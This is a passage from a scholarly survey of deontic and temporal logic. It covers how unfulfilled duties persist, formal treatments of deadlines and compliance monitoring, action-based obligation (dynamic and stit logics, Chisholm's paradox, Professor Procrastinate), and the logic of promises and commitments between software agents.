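In *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, Broersen and Brunel (2008) examine why an unfulfilled duty should carry over from one day to the next, which they call the propagation property. They begin with a product of temporal and deontic logic, a simple combination in which the ideal histories are the same at every moment. Propagation fails in this logic. Suppose there are two ideal histories, one where you pay on Monday and one where you pay on Tuesday. On Monday you ought to pay sooner or later, because you do so on both.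 If you don't pay on Monday, then on Tuesday the payment on the first ideal history is already in the past. It is no longer true on all the ideal histories that you will pay, so the duty has disappeared without being fulfilled.

Broersen and Brunel solve this by considering only ideal histories with the same past as the actual one. On Tuesday, the only such history is the one where you pay that day, so you still ought to pay. This works unless you have violated a duty about the present moment. In that case the logic switches to a lower level of ideality, much as the best history still open after a broken promise is the one where you apologise.

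### Deadlines by the clock

So far a deadline has been a condition that becomes true at some step. This is enough for "before the guest arrives", but contracts also contain deadlines like "within one week of delivery", which require a logic that can measure time.

In *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, Dignum and Kuiper (1997) presented a logic for describing a software agent's agenda, meaning what it has to do and when. The logic can express that an agent has to act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline or periodically. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) turned to dense time, where there is always another moment between any two. They found that the definitions for discrete time don't carry over and built a new framework in which they could again define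 all their types of deadline.

Dense time is difficult because it has no next moment. The operator X therefore has no meaning, and one can't say that an action takes one step. Dignum and colleagues point out that actions must then have a duration. As a result, a violation can be certain before the deadline. If a bank transfer takes a day and you haven't started it by Thursday evening, you can no longer pay by Friday noon.

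Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, use discrete steps but give each one a clock time. At each step either the state changes or time passes, never both. Time must eventually exceed every limit, because otherwise the clock could keep getting closer to a deadline without ever reaching it. A norm consists of a trigger, something to achieve and the time allowed for achieving it. For example, the norm (pay, receipt, 1) means that once the buyer has paid, the seller has one day to send a receipt. If the buyer pays at noon on Monday, the seller's obligation has a deadline of noon on Tuesday.

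The set D contains the norms whose obligations end at the deadline. It includes the wedding cake norm but not the invoice norm. In both cases, the model records a violation if the deadline passes before the obligation is fulfilled.

When a trigger sets a deadline, it may be unclear whether the deadline changes if the trigger occurs again. Suppose a fire alarm means that everyone has to leave within 10 minutes. It starts at 9:00 and is still ringing at 9:05. If each moment of ringing created a new obligation, the deadline would have moved to 9:15 and would keep moving, so people could stay in the building as long as the alarm rang. But if someone announces at 9:00 that everyone has 10 minutes to leave and repeats the announcement at 9:02, it is reasonable to think they now have until 9:12.

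Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call this deadline shifting, and they represent the two cases with two relations between norms. A norm can *block* another, so that an obligation already in force prevents a new one, or it can *cancel* another, so that the new obligation replaces the old one. The alarm norm blocks itself and the announcement norm cancels itself. They also forbid endless chains of cancellations, which could postpone a deadline forever. They prove that, with this restriction and if norms can cancel only themselves, an obligation that nobody ever fulfils eventually leads to a violation.

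Their model identifies an obligation by its content and its deadline. In their example, a driver has to pay a 50-euro fine within two weeks and gets another 50-euro fine before the two weeks are over. These count as two obligations because their deadlines differ. But under their rule for fulfilment, as soon as something is true, every obligation to achieve it ends, whatever its deadline. If both obligations are simply to pay 50 euros, a single payment therefore settles both fines. This is the same problem as with the March and April rent. To prevent it, the content has to specify which fine the payment is for.

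The model also allows for people noticing violations late. It records a violation at the first step after the deadline, so if the clock moves from 11:00 to 17:00 in one step, a noon deadline produces a violation at 17:00. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest matching the longest gap between steps to how often the organisation checks for violations. Since the record includes the deadline, a teacher can still calculate how late an assignment is and deduct marks accordingly.

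### Monitoring start times and deadlines

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk left it to later work to compute these records as time passes. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem for data protection. GUCON is a framework for policies about how people may use data, such as a rule that a company must delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request. A database stores facts and logged actions, and a program compares them with the policy.

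In the extended framework, an obligation has a start time, a deadline or both. One of their examples is about a hospital, where a doctor has to sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. The program can assign the obligation several states at once:

- *active*: the time is between the start and the deadline.
- *not satisfied*: it is active and the doctor hasn't signed yet.
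- *fulfilled*: the doctor signed between the start and the deadline.
- *expired*: the deadline has passed.
- *violated*: the deadline has passed and the doctor hasn't signed.

Suppose the patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30. When the program checks the next morning, it reports the obligation as both fulfilled and expired, and finds no breach of the policy.

An obligation without a deadline can never be violated in GUCON. For example, one hospital rule requires a doctor to share a treatment plan with the patient once the lab results are ready. The rule has a start time but no deadline, so a doctor who never shares the plan never violates it. An obligation with a deadline ends when the deadline passes, because the framework defines "expired" as no longer enforceable. GUCON can therefore represent an obligation that ends at its deadline, such as delivering a wedding cake, but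 not one that continues after it, such as paying an invoice, unless someone adds a separate rule for late payment.

Akaichi and colleagues tested the speed of their program on artificial medical records for 100 patients. They used policies of up to 21 rules and databases of up to a million facts, and the running time grew linearly with both. They also wrote ten test cases to check that the program assigns the right states. In each, the person responsible either acts in time or hasn't acted at all.

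The formal definition and the algorithm disagree about someone who acts late, which none of the test cases covers. Suppose the doctor signs at 23:30, an hour after the deadline. By the definition, an obligation is violated only if the log contains no signature at all, so a check at 23:00 finds a violation but a check at midnight doesn't. At midnight the obligation is merely expired, because the signature came too late to fulfil it. The algorithm also counts a late signature as a violation, so it still reports one at midnight.

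The algorithm's answer is better for checking compliance, and it agrees with Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's rule that a violation, once recorded, stays on the record. One could defend the definition by saying that a late signature makes up for the delay, but then the framework would need a way to record the delay, and an auditor who looks only at the midnight report would never learn of it.

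## Obligations to act: choice, ability and future conduct

A deadline formula can express that nobody signed a report in time, but not whether the doctor forgot or was stuck in a lift. Most of the logics discussed so far attach obligation to statements, as in "it ought to be that the report has a signature". Some logicians attach it to what a person does, because a statement leaves out whose duty it is and what that person can do about it. Actions also depend on one another. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, give the example of someone who may have to buy supplies at the hardware store before he can help his neighbour. They add that von Wright applied obligation to types of act in 1951 and later argued that deontic logic needs a theory of action as its foundation.

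### Actions that lead to violations

John-Jules Meyer published a logic of this kind in 1988. He built it on dynamic logic, in which [α]p means that p holds after every way of doing the action α. Write −α for not doing α. An action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation, and obligatory if not doing it does:

- O(−α) = [α]Viol
- O α = [−α]Viol

On one definition, an action is permitted if at least one way of doing it avoids a violation. On a stricter definition, an action is forbidden if at least one way of doing it leads to a violation, so driving home is forbidden because you could speed on the way. Anglberger compares the two in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* and finds both rather coarse.

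In Meyer's logic, the first three sentences about the broken promise become:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O keep | you ought to keep your promise |
| [keep] O(−apologise) | after keeping it, you ought not to apologise |
| [−keep] O apologise | after not keeping it, you ought to apologise |

The two duties about apologising arise in different states, so they don't conflict. The formalisation correctly implies that if you don't keep your promise, you will be in violation and ought to apologise.

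Dynamic logic has no formula for the fourth sentence, that you don't keep your promise, because it describes what would follow from an action but can't express that someone actually performs it. Meyer acknowledges this in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a 2019 retrospective. One could add a predicate, DONE, for actions already performed. DONE(−keep) and the third formula then yield O apologise. But this combines with O keep into a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the pragmatic oddity returns. The derivation assumes that the duty to keep the promise is still in force after the breach, which is not the case in logics with dated obligations.

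### After a forbidden act, everything is forbidden

In 2008 Albert Anglberger published a more damaging argument:

1. If α is forbidden, then doing α together with anything else is forbidden.
2. "α, then β" is one way of doing α. So if α is forbidden, "α, then β" is forbidden too.
3. "α, then β" leads to a violation exactly when, after α, β leads to one. So after a forbidden action, every action is forbidden.

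Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, calls the second step the "theorem of excluded Robin Hood". Under this theorem, if stealing from the rich is forbidden, so is stealing from the rich and then giving to the poor.

Breaking your promise is forbidden, so by the third step it is forbidden not to apologise afterwards, which means you ought to apologise. The third formula about the promise therefore follows from the first and is redundant. By the same reasoning, apologising is also forbidden.

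The problem gets worse if we add a counterpart of axiom D, that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it. After a forbidden action you would have such a pair of duties, so the axiom implies that there is no state after a forbidden action. Nobody can therefore perform a forbidden action, and every action that someone can perform, including murder, is permitted.

Meyer replies that this argument misuses his algebra of actions. In the algebra, "steal" covers every course of behaviour that begins with stealing, including "steal, then return the money". But his semantics also specifies when a violation has to hold. Stealing leads to a violation immediately, and whether a violation remains after the thief returns the money depends on the second act. Two descriptions that are equal in the algebra therefore can't always replace each other in a formula about duties.

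The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the rules in its version of the proof to Meyer's 1988 article, so the two sides disagree about what the original system allows. Meyer's reading blocks the paradox, but some standard laws of dynamic logic then fail. For example, p can hold after α and after β without holding after "α or β".

Ron van der Meyden found the opposite problem. Because permission depends only on the final state, a harmless act can excuse an earlier crime. If you may open a door after killing the president, the logic implies that you may kill the president and then open the door. His own logic avoids this by permitting a sequence of acts only if each step is permitted.

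Meyer and his colleagues later gave each norm its own violation constant. This helps with the case of Jones, who would tell his neighbours that he is coming before he sets out. One norm requires him to go, and another forbids him to tell them and then not go. He violates both if he tells them and stays at home, but only the first if he stays at home without telling them. This approach handles secondary duties that come before the breach better than dated obligations did. However, Pasotti notes that the old paradoxes recur for each constant separately.

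### Seeing to it that something happens

Dynamic logic has names for actions, whereas stit logics, which began with work by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff around 1990, describe actions only by their results. The formula [a]p means that agent a sees to it that p.

At each moment in a tree of histories, an agent's possible choices divide the open histories into groups. Choosing one group rules out the rest. Chance, other people and later choices determine which history in the chosen group comes about. The formula [a]p, read as "a sees to it that p", is true if p holds on every history in that group. The deliberative version, which Bartha uses, also requires that p is not already settled. For example, nobody sees to it that the sun rises tomorrow, because that is already settled.

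Stit can distinguish between two people who fail to turn up to help on Friday, one because he stays in bed and the other because his train breaks down. The first sees to it that he doesn't help, because his choice leaves open no history in which he helps. The second doesn't see to this, because his choice left open some histories in which he arrives.

Bartha's definition of obligation adapts Anderson's, with □ for "it is settled that":

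O[a]p = □(¬[a]p → Viol)

Under this definition, if no choice guarantees that you will arrive, you will violate an obligation to see to it that you help, whatever you choose. A reasonable rule can therefore only require you to set out. Pasotti also considers a weaker definition, under which there is a violation only if the agent sees to it that p is false. A person who stays in bed then violates the obligation, but a person who takes the train does not.

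Bartha applies O only to statements that an agent sees to something. The rule about the car's warning light would then have to be a duty of the car, which is implausible according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Bartha's version of Chisholm's set

With [j] for "Jones sees to it that", Bartha translates Chisholm's sentences as:

- O[j] go
- O[j]([j] go → [j] tell)
- O[j](¬[j] go → [j]¬[j] tell)
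- ¬[j] go

These formulas are consistent. The last two would imply a duty not to tell only if Jones couldn't go, and he still can.

Pasotti objects that this avoids the contradiction by blocking the wrong inference. Suppose Jones can go or stay at home, and can tell his neighbours he is coming or say nothing, and that every combination except going and telling involves a violation. If he stays at home and says nothing, all four formulas are true, but so is O[j] tell, because there is a violation unless he tells. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he isn't.

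Prior's objection to O(p → q) also applies to the third formula. Given that Jones could stay at home and tell, the third formula follows from the first, because he goes in every case where there is no violation.

### Ranking choices by their outcomes

John Horty, in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), gives each history a value instead of using a violation constant. One choice is better than another if every outcome it allows is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and the reverse doesn't hold. When other agents are involved, Horty makes this comparison separately for each combination of their choices. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better. If there are finitely many choices, an agent ought to see to it that p when every optimal choice guarantees p.

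His gambling example shows why this differs from looking for the best history. You can keep $5 or bet it, and a bet leaves you with either $10 or nothing. On the best history you bet and win, so the definition of obligation used for the broken-promise tree implies that you ought to bet. But you can't choose to win. Betting could leave you better or worse off than keeping the money, so neither choice beats the other, and you have no duty to bet or to keep the money.

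A ranking also distinguishes the three ways Jones can go wrong, which Viol treats alike. If we compare only the choices where he stays at home, silence is best. Pasotti thinks Horty's framework would solve Chisholm's paradox fairly easily, but doesn't adopt it because he doesn't want to commit to something like utilitarianism.

### Duties that change from one step to the next

Bartha's translation of Chisholm's set doesn't use temporal operators. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines stit with "next", "until" and a separate obligation operator for each agent. Time runs in numbered steps. At each step, the model marks at least one of an agent's possible actions as allowed, and the agent ought to see to whatever every one of her allowed actions guarantees. Because the model specifies the allowed actions directly, it needs neither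 a ranking nor a violation constant.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is valid. This answers a question that Roberto Ciuni and Emiliano Lorini raised about temporal stit logic, with obligation added.

One axiom makes an agent's present duties settled, so no one's action at this step can change what she ought to do now. Actions can change her duties at the next step, however, and the logic can express this ability as a legal power. If someone offers to sell you a phone, you can make a choice that guarantees you will owe the money and the seller will owe you the phone at the next step.

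Their treatment of open-ended duties is less convincing. They write a promise without a date as F O[a]p, which means a duty will be in force at some point. But someone who has made a promise already has a duty. For a loan without a repayment date, they use "until" to say that the borrower ought to pay interest until she repays the principal. In their semantics, an "until" formula is true only if its end point eventually arrives, so the formula is false of a borrower who never repays, even if she owes interest every year.

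Moving "eventually" inside the obligation leaves the duty without a time limit. In *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006), Broersen admits that someone who ought to return a library book some day can still violate that duty by burning the book. But a smoker who ought to stop some day can hardly destroy his own ability to stop, so Broersen concludes that at least some duties to achieve something need a deadline.

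### Strategies for missing a deadline

The deadline operator based on CTL covers every possible future but doesn't represent which agents control which outcomes. Broersen replaces CTL with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express what a group of agents can ensure. A strategy is a rule that fixes an agent's choice in every state she might reach. A group can ensure an outcome if its members have strategies that together bring it about, whatever the other agents do.

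His operator O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) has a place for the penalty, ξ, so the March rent and the April rent can have different penalties. It is true of an agent when:

*She has no strategy that ensures that δ arrives, that she hasn't achieved ρ by then, and that she avoids ξ at that point.*

You are obliged to meet a deadline if you can't ensure that you both miss it and avoid a penalty. In Broersen's example, Dutch drivers have to signal before they turn off, and the penalty for not doing so is the risk of a fine. A driver can also comply by never turning, so for a real deadline Broersen adds the condition that the deadline, δ, is certain to arrive after a given number of steps.

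This definition doesn't require you to be able to meet the deadline. A tenant with a frozen bank account still counts as obliged to pay by Friday, even if she can neither pay in time nor escape the penalty. Broersen offers a variant that respects "ought implies can" by requiring that you have a strategy for achieving ρ in time.

He also defines a "deliberate" version, which requires that the agent be able to fail. This handles the case of the coffee you have already bought, because you can no longer fail to buy it. But it also excludes some ordinary duties. Suppose you have to tidy your room before the arrival of a guest who may never come. You have no strategy that ensures the guest arrives to an untidy room, so the deliberate version implies that you have no duty to tidy it.

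Broersen adds a deadline to Chisholm's example, after which it is too late for Jones to help. Jones ought to help before the deadline, and to tell his neighbours before he helps. If it is settled that he won't help in time, he ought not to tell them before the deadline. The fourth premise is that it is settled that he won't help in time. Jones then has a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, but no contradiction follows, since the formulas imply only that he will incur one of the penalties. He will incur the penalty for not helping whatever he does, and the only penalty he can still avoid is the one for telling his neighbours, so he should say nothing.

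This works because Jones can no longer help. But the fourth premise is then stronger than Chisholm's sentence, and it contradicts the first premise in the variant that respects "ought implies can". Broersen thinks it would be better to treat the fourth sentence as an intention. Claßen and Delgrande add a simple notion of intention to their logic for this kind of case, so that a duty to tell can depend on an action the agent has committed to perform later.

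### Professor Procrastinate

Ethicists also ask whether your own future conduct should affect what you ought to do now. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. If he declined, someone less qualified would write it. If he accepted, though, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. Only his own later choices would stop him from writing it.

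According to *possibilism*, he ought to accept, because accepting is the first step of the best plan he can carry out. The definition of obligation in terms of the best open history gives the same answer. Possibilists argue that he can accept and write the review, and that his laziness shouldn't release him from a duty. Standard deontic logic also supports them, since it implies that if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept.

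According to *actualism*, which Jackson and Pargetter defended, he ought to decline because of what he would actually do if he accepted. If a co-author were going to let the editor down, everyone would agree that the professor should take this into account, and it seems arbitrary to ignore the same fact about himself. An editor who knew him well would hope that he declined. Jackson and Pargetter still hold that he ought to accept and write, because doing both is better than any other option, so they must reject the inference from "he ought to accept and write" to "he ought to accept".

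Each view has an uncomfortable consequence. Possibilism implies that the professor ought to accept the review, even though the editor will then never receive it. Actualism implies that a man who would poison two relatives unless he poisoned one ought to poison one, although he could easily poison nobody.

Horty's comparison of single choices favours neither accepting nor declining, because accepting allows both the best and the worst outcome, as betting does. But unlike a gambler, who can't choose to win, the professor can choose to write. If we compare whole strategies instead, accepting and then writing is the best.

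A possibilist can accept much of the actualist's advice as a conditional obligation. The professor ought to decline if he won't write the review, because declining is better than accepting and not writing. The two sides disagree about whether the fact that he won't write it means he ought to decline now. This is close to the dispute about factual detachment, where Judith DeCew insisted that a condition must be settled before it produces a duty. The professor can still write the review until he turns down the invitation, so on her view he has no duty to decline. Pasotti's objection to Bartha seems to depend on the actualist answer, because it requires Jones to keep quiet because he won't go, even though he still could.

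Suppose the professor would write the review if he both accepted and promised a colleague a draft by the end of the month. Possibilists would allow him to make this promise but wouldn't require it, since he can write the review without it. Actualists would say he ought to make it, because it would lead him to write the review.

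## Promises and conditional commitments

If Professor Procrastinate promised his colleague a draft, the promise would create a duty to her even if he never wrote a word, and she could release him from it. Formulas like O p and O(ρ ≤ δ) describe what ought to happen and by when, but they don't represent the act that created the duty or the person who can waive it.

### What a promise adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) lists several peculiarities of the duties that promises create. You owe it to everyone not to harm them, but you owe a promised lift home only to the person you promised it to. You also choose whether to take on the duty, since you don't have to make promises. And promising seems to create the duty directly, by an act of will, which David Hume found so mysterious that he compared promising to transubstantiation. Someone who deliberately damages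 a neighbour's fence also acquires a duty, but not by declaring that she has it.

*An Update Semantics for Promises and Other Obligation-Creating Speech Acts* (Kurji 2012) points out that the promisee can waive the duty at any time before the promisor acts, without anyone else's consent. The promisor can only ask her to do so. If you promised your grandmother to look after her dog and she has died, nobody can release you, which may be why such promises feel especially binding. Breaking a promise usually creates further duties, such as the duty to apologise.

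Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Most of the dispute doesn't affect a logic of promises, but some of it changes when the duty begins and ends. *Expectational* accounts base the duty on the promisee's reliance, and *conventional* accounts base it on the social practice of promising. Suppose you promise a neighbour to mow his lawn tomorrow, and by this evening he has forgotten. He no longer relies on the promise, so on an expectational account the duty seems to lapse even though he never waived it. On a conventional account it continues. But conventional accounts have trouble explaining why you owe the duty to him in particular. T. M. Scanlon objected that if breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the practice, everyone who takes part has the same complaint.

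Both kinds of account require *uptake*, meaning that the promisee must receive the promise as a promise. Kurji gives two conditions for it. First, the promisee must believe that the promisor can do what he promises, so a beggar who offers you a million euros tomorrow for ten euros today hasn't succeeded in promising anything. Second, the promisee must not be against what is promised. A mother who "promises" to cancel the internet service unless her daughter tidies her room is making a threat, and even if it were a promise, the daughter would waive it at once.

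Kurji's logic treats a promise as a sequence of changes. It begins by testing whether the promisor can act and whether the promisee wants him to. If both tests succeed, the promisor acquires an obligation and the promisee comes to believe that the promisor will act.

Stit logic can represent the act of promising itself. Karpov, in *What Ought to Be Done for Imperative Logic*, treats commands and promises as actions that create obligations. If a commands b to bring about p, then a sees to it that b ought to see to it that p. For a promise, a and b would be the same person. Karpov found that the act must come before the duty. Present duties are settled, as in Rong and Ding's logic, so a formula that puts both at the same moment can never be true. Karpov also proves that someone under a command can still refrain from obeying it. This is equally important for promises, because a logic of violation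 is needed only if promises can be broken.

### The life of a commitment

Computer scientists who design systems of interacting software agents use the word *commitment* for an obligation that one agent owes to another. Verdicchio and Colombetti, in *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication*, explain that commitments are attractive because they are public and a system can record them, whereas others can only guess at an agent's beliefs and intentions.

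A commitment has up to four parts, which we can write as C(debtor, creditor, condition, content). The debtor is whoever owes something, whether or not it is money. If a buyer tells a seller "I will pay if you deliver", the result is C(buyer, seller, deliver, pay). For an unconditional promise, the condition is something trivially true. The life of the buyer's commitment can include these events:

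| Event | Who brings it about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| creation | the buyer | the conditional commitment is in force |
| activation | the seller, by delivering | the buyer owes the payment unconditionally |
| discharge | the buyer, by paying | the commitment ends |
| release | the seller | the commitment ends without a payment |
| cancellation | the buyer | the commitment ends without a payment |
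| violation | no particular act is necessary | the buyer can no longer pay as promised |

*Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, by Mallya, Yolum and Singh, defines most of these events but has no separate place for the condition. It also lets the debtor delegate his task and the creditor assign her claim to someone else, as when a shop sells a customer's debt to a collection agency. In both cases the old commitment ends and a new one begins.

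Their commitments do have an identifier, which distinguishes two debts with the same content, such as the March and April rent. The debtor may then be able to get out of one while still owing the other.

The cancellation rule doesn't fit promises well. Only the debtor can cancel, whereas the power to end a promised duty belongs to the person who received the promise. A breach also requires that the commitment has stayed active until the moment of the breach, so a debtor who cancels on Thursday can't be in breach on Friday, which suits a hotel booking with free cancellation but not a promise. Mallya and colleagues note that debtors generally make up for a cancellation with another commitment, but their definition of a breach doesn't require it.

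The two groups also differ about what can happen after a breach. Mallya and colleagues allow no further operations on the commitment, which keeps the breach on record but also prevents the creditor from forgiving a debtor who has missed a deadline. Verdicchio and Colombetti allow cancellation at any time. This seems closer to forgiveness, because a cancelled commitment no longer counts as violated, but their logic has operators for the past and can still express that it once was.

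### Coupons, warranties and the weather

Mallya and colleagues wanted to describe business promises, which often concern periods of time rather than single dates. Their logic can require a proposition to hold at some moment in a period, which corresponds to an achievement obligation, or at every moment in it, which corresponds to a maintenance obligation. For example, a travel agent who wants her client to be able to take any flight on a certain day needs the airline to keep a ticket valid throughout that day.

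The periods can also be nested. A car-hire company that offers a free week in January has to provide a car on every day of some week within that month. The language has variables for dates and can add durations to them, so it can describe a week without fixing the start date.

Two of their examples are about offers that go wrong because of their dates:

- A hotel gives out a discount coupon that expires today, but customers can use it only during the spring break, which is still a long way off.
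- A car-hire company guarantees that a car won't break down for two days, and promises a replacement if it does. A customer hires a car on a Friday, and the company is closed at weekends.

One can tell that the hotel coupon is worthless just from its dates. Two periods can be related in thirteen ways, such as one coming before the other or one falling inside the other. Mallya and colleagues examine all thirteen for one combination of "at some moment" and "at every moment", and find five in which nobody could ever determine whether the debtor had kept the commitment. In one of these, the outer period ends before the inner one begins, as with the coupon. A program could therefore reject such an offer as soon as someone makes it.

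The warranty is less straightforward, because what the company owes depends on the exact condition. If the condition is that the car breaks down within two days, a breakdown on Saturday activates the commitment, and the company still owes the customer a car when it opens on Monday. If the condition is that she *reports* a breakdown within two days, she can't meet it while the company is closed, so the guarantee covers a period in which nobody can claim under it. Separating the commitment's condition from its content makes this easy to see.

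Verdicchio and Colombetti ask when a commitment counts as fulfilled or violated. They treat guarantees that something is true as commitments, along with promises to act. Suppose that at 4 p.m. an agent commits herself to the claim that it will rain until midnight. At 6 p.m. it is still raining, and the commitment is neither fulfilled nor violated. If the rain stops at 6:01, the commitment is violated at that moment. If the rain continues, the commitment is fulfilled at midnight.

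Their definitions use the notion of being settled, but they look back to the time of the promise:

- *Fulfilled*: it is now settled that the content was true when the agent made the commitment.
- *Violated*: it is now settled that the content was false when she made it.
- *Pending*: neither is settled yet.

As time passes and possible histories are ruled out, a pending commitment can become fulfilled or violated. A commitment that it will rain some day can be fulfilled but never violated within a finite time, and the reverse is true of a commitment that it will always rain.

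On these definitions, a breach can come before the deadline. If a seller promises a painting by Friday and it burns on Tuesday, he is in breach on Tuesday because it is then settled that he won't deliver it. Mallya and colleagues' definition has the same result, because a breach occurs once there is no future in which the debtor fulfils the commitment. The rules for the 30-day invoice, by contrast, detect a violation only after the deadline. The earlier date seems more useful to the buyer, who can start looking for another painting, though it may be harsh on a seller who didn't cause the fire.

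The definitions can also count a commitment as fulfilled too early. In a model where it rains on every possible future, the agent fulfils her commitment the moment she makes it. Verdicchio and Colombetti reply that such a model leaves out something we know about the weather, and add the premise that at every moment it is possible both that it will rain next and that it won't.

A further gap is that Verdicchio and Colombetti's basic axiom requires no uptake (acceptance) from the creditor when a debtor makes a commitment of her own accord. In their system, a request creates only a *precommitment*, which becomes a commitment when the receiver, who is the future debtor, accepts it. An order creates a commitment directly. Kurji's condition about the promisee's wishes would have to come from the rules for sending a valid message, which Verdicchio and Colombetti leave to the designer of the system.

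### Commitment in temporal stit logic

Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, defines commitment in terms of agency, time and violation. His version of stit logic is called T-STIT. It has a separate violation constant for each pair of agents, so Viol(i, j) means that agent i doesn't fulfil her commitment to agent j. In the notation used so far, i is committed to j to bring about p when:

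□(¬F[i]p → G Viol(i, j)) ∧ ¬[i]p

The first half means that on every open history where i never sees to it that p, now or later, she is in violation towards j forever. The second half means that she isn't already seeing to it that p, since a commitment ends when the debtor fulfils it. In Lorini's example, a researcher accepts a conference chair's request to review some articles. She wrongs the chair on every history where she never reviews them.

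Several sensible results follow. Nobody can be committed to a logical truth, because everyone trivially sees to it already. Someone who is committed to lending a friend a car and to lending him a motorbike isn't thereby committed to lending him both at once. Commitments also persist, so if the reviewer is committed now, at some later time she will either write the reviews or still be committed to writing them.

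Lorini acknowledges that persistence depends on the assumption that nobody cancels the commitment. In practice the chair might give the articles to someone else. On that history the first reviewer never writes the reviews and wrongs nobody, so by the definition she was never committed. The deadline operator had the same difficulty, and writing the release into the formula would again resolve it. But the difficulty is more serious here, because the creditor's power to release the debtor is part of what makes an obligation a commitment.

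If the reviewer never writes the reviews, Viol is true from the beginning of the history, even on the day she accepts. This is consistent, because Viol describes the history as a whole. But without a deadline the violation may never be settled, since she could always still write the reviews. A duty to apologise that begins when the violation is settled would then never begin. Lorini leaves deadlines to later work, but secondary duties seem to need them.

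### "I will pay if you deliver"

Most commercial promises are conditional. There are at least three ways to formalise the buyer's promise, and they differ in what she owes before delivery and in what happens if she locks the gate so that the seller can't deliver.

| Reading | Formula | Before delivery | If she locks the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a duty that arises on delivery | deliver → O pay | she has no duty | she never acquires one |
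| a duty to make the conditional true | O(deliver → pay) | she must not end up with an unpaid delivery | she has kept her promise |
| a conditional obligation | O(pay/deliver) | she ought to pay, given delivery | she has neither kept nor broken it |

G. R. Grice defended a version of the view that the duty arises on delivery. He held that someone can be said to have promised only once the condition is fulfilled. W. R. Carter objected that no obligation then begins when the promise is made, although creating an obligation is the whole point of promising. Kurji, who reports the exchange, thinks the real trouble is that time isn't represented. A formula can state that, from Monday on, a delivery will produce a duty to pay. But it doesn't explain what the seller gives up if he says on Tuesday that the goods are a present. If the buyer has no duty yet, there is nothing to release her from. The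 formula is also true whenever the seller doesn't deliver, a weakness familiar from Chisholm's puzzle.

If the promise is a duty to make "deliver → pay" true, the buyer is under an obligation from the start. But she fulfils it at any moment when there is no delivery. Verdicchio and Colombetti illustrate this with a commitment that if there is lightning, thunder will follow. If there is no lightning when the agent makes the commitment, she has fulfilled it immediately. They suggest two better versions of the content:

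- *Always*: whenever there is lightning, thunder follows. In the buyer's case this is a standing order, which she can violate but never finally fulfil as long as deliveries remain possible.
- *As soon as*: the first time there is lightning, thunder follows. This is a single purchase.

Both versions prevent the promise from being fulfilled too early, but the buyer can still escape it by making delivery permanently impossible. It is then settled that no unpaid delivery will ever occur, so she counts as having done what she promised. This is the worst of the three results, since sabotage becomes a way of keeping one's word. Lorini's definition doesn't help either, because a buyer who sees to it that there is no delivery also sees to it that "deliver → pay" is true.

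However, the same formula gives the right result in a different case. Suppose the buyer loses all her money before the seller has sent the goods. It is now settled that she won't pay, so she can make the conditional true only if there is no delivery. The formula therefore implies that she ought to prevent delivery, for instance by telling the seller not to send anything. Neither of the other formulas implies this.

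The conditional obligation O(pay/deliver) ranks histories with a delivery and a payment above histories with a delivery and no payment. It is in force from the start, so the seller can waive it even before delivery. The absence of a delivery isn't enough to make it true, and once delivery is settled, it produces a duty to pay. These properties make it the closest match to the four-part commitment and its activation. But it doesn't rank histories with a delivery above histories without one, so a buyer who locks the gate to prevent delivery doesn't violate it.

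All three readings let the buyer avoid paying by preventing delivery, so the promise needs an addition. One option is to extend the condition to "if you deliver, or if I see to it that you can't". The stit operator in this condition distinguishes a buyer who locks the gate from one whose seller has a broken van. Another option is to add a separate duty not to obstruct delivery. The extended condition makes an obstructive buyer owe the full price, which seems right if the seller is a painter who has finished a portrait, but too much if the seller can still sell the goods to someone else. A separate duty with its own remedy fits the second case better.

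The psychologist Sieghard Beller proposed reading "if" in such promises as "if and only if", because people who hear "if you buy me a pint, I will edit your thesis" conclude that without a pint there will be no editing. Kurji objects that, on this reading, the speaker would break his promise by editing the thesis for nothing. Listeners seem to infer that there will be no editing from the speaker's purpose, which is to get a drink, and not from anything he has promised.

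### Two promises for the same Friday

Suppose that on Monday you promise Ann to help her move house on Friday evening. On Wednesday, having forgotten this, you promise Ben to look after his children at the same time in another town. Neither releases you. If both promises create obligations, you help Ann in every acceptable world, so you don't look after Ben's children in any of them. You therefore ought to look after them and also ought not to, which axiom D rules out. Adding dates to the obligations doesn't remove the conflict, because both are in force from Wednesday on.

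Axiom D can hold for all obligations only if one of the promises doesn't bind you. If the second promise is void because you were no longer free to make it, Ben has no complaint when you don't turn up, and if it replaces the first, Ann has none. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, treat a later, incompatible promise as a withdrawal of the earlier one. But then anyone could get out of a promise by making another, and the promisee's power to release would matter very little. It is more natural to say that you owe something to both of them and will have to let one down.

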